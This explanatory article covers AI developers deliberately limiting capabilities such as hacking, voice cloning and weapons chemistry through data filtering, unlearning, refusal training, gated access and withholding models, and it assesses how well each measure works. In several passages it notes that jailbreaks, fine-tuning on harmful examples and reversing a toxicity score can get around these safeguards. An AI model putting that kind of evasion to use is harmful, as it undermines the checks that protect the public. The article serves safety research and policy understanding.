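# Leaving an AI capability unoptimized on purpose as a safety choice

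## What does it mean to leave a capability unoptimized?

Leaving a capability unoptimized is an AI safety practice in which a developer chooses not to make a model as good as it could be at some measurable task, because the extra skill would mostly help people do harm. This goes against the industry's habit of scoring each new model on many tests, publishing the results and training the next model to beat them. Such a score is called a capability metric. One example is the share of photographs that a model places within 25 km of where they were taken. Nobody has much reason to want a lower score for most abilities, such as translation or arithmetic, but some developers have decided that they want one for a few abilities, such as cloning a stranger's voice or breaking into a computer network.

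The practice has no settled name. The nearest term is "capability limitation", from *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. The report uses the term for methods meant to keep a model from having a dangerous ability at all, and treats these separately from methods that leave the ability in place and control its use. Which category a decision belongs to depends on when the developer makes it during the model's development.

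### How a model gets its abilities

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of these examples, over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers don't choose its abilities one by one at this stage. The model learns chemistry because the text contains chemistry, so a developer can choose not to supply that text. Removing documents or passages on a subject before training is called data filtering.

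Next comes mid-training, which the safety report does not list separately. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and offers a working one: a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than the training that follows, in which developers mix general data with more specialised material such as code or mathematics. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening specified skills while keeping the general ones. Since the developer chooses which skills to strengthen, it can also leave one out. But it has to check the data in both phases, because the mid-training mix could reintroduce a subject that was filtered out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built models without certain biological knowledge by filtering both the 500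 billion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining text and the 50 billion tokens of mid-training text.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they let it try tasks and reward the outputs they want. The outputs are judged by people or, when a mathematics problem has a known answer, for example, by a program. Reinforcement learning with programmatic judging has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. At this stage, a developer can decline to write the examples, build the practice tasks or reward the outputs that would improve a capability. This is a deliberate choice, because a developer with a good metric for a capability often has most of what reinforcement learning needs to improve it. For example, the distance between a guessed location and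 the true one can serve as both a test score and a reward.

Fine-tuning here means further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The developer may do it, or a customer may do it through the developer's service, in which case the developer can screen the customer's data or refuse the job. If the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain its files, the developer can't screen the data, refuse the job or recall the files. Another decision, made after training, is which tools to connect to the model. A search engine, for example, lets it look up information that its weights do not contain.

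### Three conditions

An unoptimized capability is one that the developer can measure and improve but, for safety, leaves weaker than it could be.

Measurement matters because without a score, nobody can tell restraint from luck or notice if the ability rises anyway. The second condition excludes a lab that lacks the money or know-how to improve the ability, since that lab isn't holding anything back. The third condition, motive, is the hardest to establish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" of test results with each release, and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities". The card reports four hacking-related evaluations, so the company could measure the ability. It also puts the model far behind Mythos 5, Anthropic's own stronger system, which suggests that the company knew how to go further, although a generally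 weaker model might never reach that level. But the quoted description doesn't include Anthropic's reason for leaving the ability unoptimized.

A public exam on the most dangerous abilities, such as building a biological weapon, would also serve as a study guide. Researchers therefore use a proxy benchmark, which tests safer, related knowledge instead. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues built for more than $200,000 and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has about 4,000 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts chose facts that lead up to the hazardous knowledge, are closely related to it or form part of it, and they removed anything sensitive or subject to export control. One question asks which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is useful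 for gene therapy but could eventually help someone develop a biological weapon.

Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score on such a test probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on the biology part scores 46%, so a model could score in the forties without knowing any biology. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a second version that scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

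### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose a lab never thought about photo geolocation and ships a model that is bad at it. The ability doesn't count as unoptimized in the sense used here, because nobody chose to leave it weak. The distinction matters because a lab that has not thought of an ability does not test for it either, and will not notice if its next model turns out to be good at it. If the lab later tests geolocation, sees that modest effort would raise the score, and decides not to make that effort because it worries about helping stalkers, the ability then counts as unoptimized, even though the model has not changed.

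A lab that skipped chemistry training to save money meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Its model might have exactly the same weights as one from a more cautious rival, so it is fair to ask why motive should matter. I think it matters because of what happens next.

If a developer leaves a capability unoptimized to save money, that reason disappears once training gets cheaper or a customer offers to pay for the skill, whereas a safety reason should still apply. A developer can have both motives, and it benefits from presenting a cost saving as a safety choice. A fair test is whether it would still hold back if the training were free, though outsiders can rarely tell.

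A lab that trains a capability as far as it can and keeps the model in-house has not, strictly speaking, left that capability unoptimized. It has limited who can use the capability, but not how strong it is. Its staff can still use it, a thief could steal the model, and management could release it at any time. Developers do choose between restricting access and limiting the capability itself, so the two need comparing.

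### Forms of restraint, from deepest to shallowest

"Deep" here means how little of the ability is in the weights. The order is rough, and the first two forms could arguably change places.

A developer can leave a capability unoptimized by not training on the task, as Anthropic describes for Sonnet 5. The ability is then usually weak but seldom absent, because pretraining text touches on nearly everything. The developer, or anyone else able to fine-tune the model, could strengthen it with more training. Training on other things can also strengthen it unintentionally, an effect called spillover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports such a rise in hacking skill.

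Data filtering removes documents on a subject from the training data, which can leave the model with almost no knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two steps. They first flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list of biological terms, which let over 90% of documents through untouched. A small classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) could then clear the flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models, each with 6.9 billion weights, fell to about chance on the version of the biology test that doesn't show the answer options, with little or no loss in other abilities. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to weapons data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Someone who has the missing documents and the means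 to fine-tune the model on them can restore the knowledge. Pasting the relevant page into the prompt also restores it, but only for that conversation.

If the model has already learned the subject, the developer can try to remove that knowledge through further training, called unlearning. The method that Li and colleagues propose disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, while holding the weights near their original values on harmless text. The ability is then weakened or hidden rather than erased. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore it, and that a model may also infer the removed facts from related ones. Claude Opus 4.7 is a commercial example. In a post quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said of the model's hacking skills that "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The effect looks modest.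 In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it is able to fulfil. Developers show it examples, such as politely declining to give bomb-making instructions, and reward similar behaviour. The model keeps the full ability, so any user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the training, can still use it. Anyone who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples can too, and sometimes only dozens are needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

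With gated access, the developer offers an ability only to approved users or blocks it with a separate filter. Anthropic does both with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that approved organisations get Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. The ability is therefore fully present in Fable 5. The developer can enable it for anyone it chooses, and an attacker who gets past the filter can use it too.

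Last, a developer can withhold the whole model. OpenAI held its voice-cloning system Voice Engine back from general release, and in April 2026 Anthropic let only selected technology and security companies test Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026). Withholding a model doesn't change its abilities, and the developer can lift the restriction at any time. Anthropic's restriction lasted about two months, until a filtered version, Fable 5, became available to the public.

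Shallow measures can still be effective. The public cannot jailbreak a model that stays on the developer's servers and out of public reach, whereas anyone with the hardware can retrain a carefully filtered model with open weights. But filters and user checks are not part of the model files, so once the weights are public, only the measures the developer applied to the weights themselves remain. Of those, refusal training is the easiest to remove.

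### Absence or refusal?

The argument for leaving knowledge out of a model is that a jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI explaining the reasoning behind its filtering experiment, gives the example of a model without bomb-making knowledge, which will be of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Refusal has to work every time, against people who may rephrase a request, hide it in a story or break it into innocent-looking steps. Unlike leaving knowledge out, it also depends on inferring the user's intent, and an overly cautious model refuses ordinary medical questions.

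The main drawback is that legitimate users lose the ability too. The knowledge that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps someone else develop a vaccine, and Li and colleagues concede that unlearning computer-security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They propose giving the public the unlearned model and vetted professionals the original, which adds gated access. Filters also block some legitimate use. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, as CyberScoop reported. But a developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, while adding knowledge that was never in the weights takes more training.

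Giving the model a document can also make up for the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions together with a research abstract containing the answer, and the models did nearly as well as unfiltered ones. This is a weakness for open-weight models, since anyone can attach a search tool, but it is less serious because a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, it may be useful, because the developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

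Some abilities do not come from any particular set of documents, which seems to be the hardest objection to filtering training data. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may produce something dangerous by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation methods, though no filter would have flagged either. O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Filtering worked for precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of the training text, but other teams who filtered out toxic writing found that their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. If that distinction is right, developers can realistically aim to keep a model from learning the recipe for a nerve agent, but it is doubtful that they can keep it from learning persuasion, which it can pick up from almost any argument between two people. Hacking falls in between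 because it draws on both specific tricks that a developer could leave out and general programming skill that no developer wants to lose.

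## Why have developers held back voice and likeness imitation?

Voice cloning generates speech that sounds like a particular person saying words they never said. Several developers have built systems that do this well and then kept all or part of them from the public, because cloned speech can be used in fraudulent phone calls as well as dubbed videos. Nearly all of these decisions limited who could use the ability rather than how good it became, partly because of how cloning works.

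### How cloning works and how developers score it

A text-to-speech model learns from transcribed recordings of many people. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company's model, Voice Engine, learns to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text. Once trained, the model can imitate a new speaker from a 15-second clip and its transcript, without retraining. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result is close to how that person would say the new text.

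In some systems, a separate component processes the voice sample. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) uses a speaker encoder to extract timbre, the characteristic colour of a voice. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes an encoder that turns 3 to 30 seconds of audio into tokens, at 12.5 frames per second and 37 tokens per frame. One token in each frame mostly carries what the speaker says, and the other 36 carry how it sounds. The model takes these tokens, followed by the text to speak, and produces audio tokens in the same voice.

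A company that wants a speech product with several good voices therefore ends up with most of a voice-cloning system. The preset voices can be clones of actors who agreed to be cloned. The company can still decide who may supply a voice sample, and if it publishes the model, it can leave out the encoder.

The usual capability metric is speaker similarity. A separate network, trained to tell speakers apart, turns the original clip and the cloned speech into two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

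similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A score of 1 means that the lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Even two genuine recordings of one person score below 1. On a common English test, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a score of 0.734 for real speakers and 0.738 for the MiniMax system. A clone can score higher than the real person, probably because it also copies the mood and microphone sound of the sample, while people sound a little different each time they speak. The Qwen team found that its two networks often ranked the same systems in a different order, so scores from different networks are not interchangeable.

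The other kind of score comes from listeners, who rate how natural a clip sounds or how closely it resembles the speaker. A small test in *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) suggests that these are separate questions. Listeners preferred speech from the commercial service ElevenLabs to the real recording in 46 of 50 comparisons, so they were presumably not judging likeness.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI first built Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested it internally. In May 2023 it began selecting professional voice actors, and that September it launched ChatGPT's voice mode with their voices. In November it gave software developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording by an actor. Both products used Voice Engine, but neither let users supply a voice for it to copy.

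OpenAI disclosed its voice-cloning ability in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024). A small group of partners had been testing it since late 2023, and the company had chosen to "preview but not widely release this technology at this time". Some of the partners' uses had clear benefits. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. Livox, which makes communication software for people who can't speak, could offer its users distinctive voices.

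OpenAI said it held the system back because of the risk of impersonation, which it described as "especially top of mind in an election year". It also wanted others to prepare during the delay, so it urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity and called for public education, rules on the use of people's voices and better ways to trace where a recording came from. It had been demonstrating the system to policymakers since the summer of 2023 for much the same purpose.

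The partners had to get explicit consent from each original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI added a hidden watermark that identifies the audio as synthetic, and it monitored use. It said that any company releasing such a service broadly should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should keep a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people.

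The harm OpenAI wanted to avoid had already begun. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the audio earned $150 and used ElevenLabs, where cloning cost as little as $5 a month. Several startups already sold the technology, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024). OpenAI was not giving up on the market either, since the same article reports that it had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine just over a week before the announcement.

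OpenAI has since begun selling custom voices made from a recording, but only to eligible customers, who must go through its sales team. The speaker first reads a fixed consent sentence aloud, and the request fails if they depart from the script. The customer then uploads a sample of up to 60 seconds, which must match the voice in the consent recording. An organisation can create at most 20 such voices. Any customer of OpenAI's developer service can also create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch, but the rules forbid asking for a named person's voice.

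The first of the two conditions from 2024 is now a working procedure. The instructions for customers don't mention the second, a list of protected voices. The procedure also assumes that the consent recording is genuine, which is less safe to assume now that other tools can produce a sentence in anyone's voice. Vetting customers presumably reduces some of that risk. In the terms of the previous section, OpenAI has moved from withholding a system to gated access.

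### Describing a system without releasing it

Meta announced Voicebox in mid-2023. The Stack reported that it needed only two seconds of audio and clearly outperformed VALL-E, Microsoft's system at the time. Meta usually favoured open release, but it withheld both the model and the code. The Independent noted that the company cited "the potential for misuse and unintended harm" without naming any specific harms.

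Meta did publish the method. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues describe training the model to fill in missing stretches of speech from the surrounding audio and the text. This training alone teaches the model to clone voices. A user supplies a clip as the surrounding audio, and the model fills the gap after it with new words in the same voice.

At Microsoft, Eskimez, Wang and colleagues (2024) picked up the idea in *E2 TTS*, training a simpler model on the same kind of exercise and reporting results comparable to Voicebox or better. In October 2024, a third group presented a model based on E2 TTS in *F5-TTS* (2024), and anyone can download its weights. It has 336 million parameters, against Voicebox's 330 million. According to *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025), its training data came mainly from an open collection of YouTube speech. Within about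 a year and a half, an ability that Meta had judged too risky to release was free to download, without anyone needing to steal or leak anything.

Like Meta, Microsoft withheld its voice model, VALL-E 2. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls it "purely a research project", with no plans for a product or public access, and names two risks, fooling voice identification and impersonating a specific speaker. If anyone extends such a system to the voices of real strangers, the company wants a protocol to confirm the speaker's approval and a model that detects synthetic speech. Microsoft also described VALL-E 2 as the first system to reach "human parity", meaning that on two standard collections of recordings it made fewer word errors than the real speech and listeners rated it higher for both naturalness and similarity. Those results are close to the highest these tests can register, so Microsoft withheld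 a system whose voice imitation it had already optimized.

### Releasing a model without the part that copies

In July 2025, the Paris research lab Kyutai published the weights of a speech model but left out its voice-cloning ability "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025). It withheld the encoder that turns a ten-second voice sample into an embedding, the set of numbers that determines which voice the model uses. It gave users ready-made embeddings for hundreds of voices instead.

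Kyutai had considered a watermark but rejected it because anyone running an open model can switch it off, and because in the lab's early experiments, compressing and decompressing the audio with Kyutai's own software removed every watermark that existing speech systems used. Leaving out a component seemed more robust. To make up for the missing ability to imitate voices, the lab asked volunteers to donate theirs. Kyutai accepted 228 of 374 submissions between June 2025 and February 2026, but donated voices don't help a patient who wants to sound like herself again.

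The arrangement had an obvious weakness, because the published model could still speak in any voice once it had the right numbers. *Unmute Encoder* describes an outsider's attempt to train a replacement for the missing part. Kyutai itself changed course in January 2026 with *Pocket TTS*, a much smaller model with 100 million weights that includes voice cloning and runs on an ordinary laptop. It needs a five-second sample, according to Harvey (2026) in *Meet Pocket TTS*. The terms of use prohibit cloning without explicit and lawful consent, but the documentation doesn't explain why the lab dropped its earlier caution. Kyutai did put the cloning weights behind an access gate and offer an ungated version without them. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* now offers the English cloning weights without the gate, as Kyutai's licence allows.

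Mistral's release of Voxtral in March 2026 looks like Kyutai's first one. The public files come with 20 preset voices, and vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, warns that cloning fails because the encoder is missing. But Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* gives no safety reason for leaving it out. It refers anyone who wants a custom voice to Mistral's own platform, and the licence rules out commercial use of the download, so the motive may well be commercial. Mistral had also given the model extra training, partly to raise speaker similarity, so it was not trying to keep similarity low.

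According to the timeline in Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company released a model on 25 August 2025 that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September it removed the text-to-speech code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe the misuse.

Others copied Microsoft's larger model in the eleven days it was available. In August 2026, a re-upload was online with Microsoft's original safety notes still attached, and Microsoft's own page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was online too. When Microsoft released a faster related model in December 2025, it supplied the voices only as embeddings, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted another voice to get in touch. Kyutai had started with the same design, but moved away from it a month after Microsoft's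 release.

### How well current tools clone a voice

Barrington and colleagues ran one of the larger listening tests. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each, then recruited 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was its clone, but typically only 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just saying yes to everything. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or artificial. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. The listeners didn't know the speakers. A relative might do better, though perhaps not over a poor phone connection during an apparent emergency.

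Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that voice clones could sound as real as human recordings but not more so. In some studies, by contrast, people judged artificial faces more human than photographs of real ones. The voice ratings were collected two years ago, in October 2024, so the result may be out of date.

Open models have since caught up with commercial ones, at least on the measures their makers report. In Kyutai's 2025 comparison on English news articles, the freely available models Chatterbox, Dia and CSM scored between 70 and 83 for speaker similarity, while ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 scored 57. Mistral reports that listeners in blind tests of cloned voices preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 68% of the time. *PilotTTS* (2026) reached higher similarity than any rival it could be compared with, using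 about 200,000 hours of recordings, less than several of those rivals had.

The quality of cloned voices still varies with the speaker. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), which examines how well cloning systems represent queer and transgender voices, listeners rated F5-TTS at about 75 for one group of speakers and 68 for the other. XTTS, another open system, scored 43 for the first group and 55 for the second. A tool's average rating therefore doesn't show how well it can copy a particular person, so a low average offers little protection.

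### Faces and video

OpenAI treated video much as it had treated voice. Fortune noted that the company had also announced its video generator, Sora, without releasing it widely. When OpenAI launched a Sora app in 2025, it based its handling of likeness on consent. Users recorded a short video of themselves to verify their identity and capture their appearance and voice, then chose who could put them in a video. The consent sentence for custom voices likewise requires the person being copied to take part.

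Such a rule works only on the service that enforces it, and voice cloning is getting easier to add to a model. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes how to give a model that generates video with sound the ability to copy a voice by adding one small layer. A developer who publishes a video model without voice cloning can't assume that nobody will add it later.

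### What the early restraint achieved

Holding back voice models did little to delay public access to voice cloning. Voicebox stayed private, but an open model built on the same idea was available within a year and a half. Kyutai's restriction lasted about six months before the lab itself released a cloning model, and Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice too late to delay access. Withholding Voice Engine can't have caused any delay, since ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning.

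Voice imitation models can be cheap to train. OpenAI remarked on how small Voice Engine was, and Kyutai pretrained its 2025 model on 32 specialised chips, whereas a leading language model takes tens of thousands. Public recordings of speech are plentiful, and both Meta and Microsoft published their methods while holding back the finished systems. In those circumstances, withholding a model delays others by roughly the time it takes to train another one. Keeping the methods secret as well might have delayed them longer, although several groups were working on similar ideas and would probably have developed them anyway.

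OpenAI's request for time to prepare is harder to judge. The company publicly warned banks and governments, which were likely to listen to it, and backed the warning with demonstrations. But the robocall two months earlier had already been a more prominent warning, and it is hard to name a precaution anyone took because Voice Engine stayed in preview.

The best argument for this restraint is scale. If OpenAI had put free cloning into ChatGPT in 2023, a very large number of people would have had it in an app they already used, and some would have copied a classmate or a former partner on a whim. Leaving the feature out probably prevented some of that casual misuse, though it would have done little to stop a determined fraudster, who could pay $5 a month for a specialist service. It also gave OpenAI time to develop a consent procedure before it had customers who would object to one.

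## What weapons chemistry has been kept out of training?

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed one score in drug-design software so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. The software was a generative model that Urbina's employer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used to propose new molecules. In under six hours, it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The team made none of them and withheld the operational details when it published the result as a warning.

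The company presented the work at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series Switzerland started in 2014 to follow how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, as *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a notice from King's College London, a co-author's university, says the result should be a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. Urbina was struck by how ordinary the run looked. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

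A drug company can't sensibly leave its model bad at predicting toxicity, because good predictions help keep harmful compounds out of medicines. Safety depended on whether the team used the toxicity score to avoid toxic molecules or to seek them, and switching took very little effort. *HybridMolGen*, a paper on another molecule generator, acknowledges the same risk. Its developers require a toxicity filter and plan to release the models with safety constraints, but anyone able to edit the code could presumably reverse or remove the filter.

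Nobody tested the new molecules, so the demonstration showed only how easily someone could redirect the search. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many already exist. The objection has some force, because an attacker has little need of a new compound when old ones are well documented, and would still have to make and handle whatever the software proposed. Language models raise a different worry, that they could explain known compounds to someone who would otherwise not understand them.

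A language model has no toxicity score to reverse, so its developer has to choose which text to leave out of training. This is hard because the same facts serve medicine, industry and weapons. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was a weapon in the First World War. Factories, poisons clinics and attackers all need to know how a compound reacts and how it harms the body. Amazon calls this a "dual mandate" in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), since one model can speed up harmless laboratory work and also make sensitive know-how easier to misuse.

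### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported an attempt to separate the harmful text from the rest. They targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and gave one combined result, so the effect on chemistry alone is unknown.

They first needed a classifier to give every training document a harmfulness score. They count six methods but list five, two of which have two versions. The method that needs the least computation measures how densely names from a list of dangerous items occur in a document. Another, FastText, learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of neighbouring words tend to appear in harmful text. A third compares two language models, one of which was trained on extra harmful material. If that model predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful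 material.

The other two methods use a language model as the judge, guided by a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. One uses a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the other prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with the constitution.

To compare the methods, the researchers needed documents known to be harmful or harmless, and since they had none, they generated them. For the harmless set, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. For the harmful set, they asked a version of the same model without refusal training to answer questions from WMDP, the proxy benchmark for weapons knowledge. They scored every classifier except the list of names, which is meant to catch only some kinds of harm. They used the F1 score, which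 combines the share of flagged documents that were really harmful with the share of harmful documents that were flagged. A perfect score is 1. The prompted Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used the small model instead. The team also tried combining the small model with the list of names, and with Sonnet as a second step, presumably to check only what the small model had flagged.

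Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. These are paired builds, two versions of a model that differ only in whether the developer applied the restraint. Removing documents would normally leave the filtered model with less training data, which could by itself lower its scores, so the team filtered a larger initial pool to let both models train on the same number of examples.

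The last choice was the threshold, the harmfulness score above which the filter removes a document. A lower threshold removes more weapons material but also more harmless science. The team tried several thresholds and reported its main result at 0.939, where it found no significant drop on any of its tests of harmless abilities.

### What a one-third cut amounts to

At that threshold, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores about 25%, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the score above that level was left:

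(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, the figure the team put in its summary. Accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting the score expected from guessing is reasonable, but it makes a small change look large when the starting score is so close to chance. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered one about 8.

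The team gives a margin of 0.4 points on each score, so the drop is probably real, but at the extremes of those margins it could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. The test is also a loose measure, since always picking the longest answer on its biology part would beat either model's overall score. The experiment shows that filtering can lower the score, but its "medium" model had little weapons knowledge to lose, so the result doesn't show how much filtering would remove from a model that had a lot.

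### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

Filtering with the small model alone lowered the weapons score, and adding the list of names did not consistently lower it further. When Sonnet was added as a second step, the filtered model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered one, even though Sonnet had ranked first on the synthetic documents.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, though a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Each synthetic document answered one exam question and was meant to be entirely harmful or entirely harmless, while a real document might be a patent or a long forum thread with two relevant sentences. Sonnet was also judging text that versions of Sonnet had written, which may have raised its score.

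Neither explanation quite accounts for a score above the unfiltered model's. The higher score may be noise, or the filter may have removed the wrong documents and the larger pool supplied more useful chemistry and biology in their place. Either way, a high classifier score is poor evidence that a filter works. The developer has to train a model on the filtered data and test it, preferably against an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

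Overly aggressive filters mainly hurt the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, so the team used the MMLU questions on those subjects to choose between filters. A classifier that learns to recognise dangerous chemistry will tend to react to the vocabulary of harmless chemistry too. Prose and code were less affected because they share little of that vocabulary. The mathematics results were noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others.

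### What developers say they remove

Few developers say they apply such a filter to models they release, but OpenAI says it did for its two open-weight gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut its use of several biology-related datasets by about half. This is cruder than filtering because it also reduces harmless biology data.

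The card's description of the training data doesn't include the share of documents removed, the threshold for removing them, or a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered data. The filter may have removed a good deal of weapons chemistry, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure that would show it. OpenAI treats "Biological and Chemical" as one risk category, but none of the five tests it lists under that heading has chemistry as its stated subject.

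The filter evidently left plenty of medical knowledge in place. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, on a test of realistic health conversations. But without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the filter lowered its score.

Other developers disclose less. Anthropic said that the training data for its Claude 4 models went through "deduplication and classification", but didn't list the subjects the classification was meant to catch. Its *Transparency Hub* is similarly general about Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither description shows whether Anthropic used the filter from the 2025 experiment in a product. Anthropic gives more detail about gated access, describing classifiers for CBRN weapons that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful material.

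Some developers filter their training data for material unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists personal data and sexual content among the material removed from Beam's training text, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. A developer that says it filtered its data "for safety" may therefore not have removed anything related to weapons.

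O'Brien and colleagues observe that none of the developers that report filtering describe how they do it. Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of forbidden terms would tell people what to look for. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, gives two less flattering reasons, competition between companies and worries about copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Biderman said. Publishing the share of text removed and the scores of a pair of models would reveal very little about weapons, so fear of misuse can't explain why developers withhold those figures too.

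### The cost to ordinary science

A filter can miss harmful documents or remove harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. The multi-stage filter for hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues built included a classifier that caught 98% of the target documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 44% of what the classifier flagged was hazardous, and that using it meant removing over 8% of the training data.

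Shilov and colleagues measured how filtering affects neighbouring subjects. They trained small models, with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter dropped only the articles labelled as biology. A strict one also dropped those on chemistry, medicine and the environment, which also contain a good deal of biology. The strict filter removed more biology knowledge, but it did much more damage to the models' knowledge of the neighbouring subjects.

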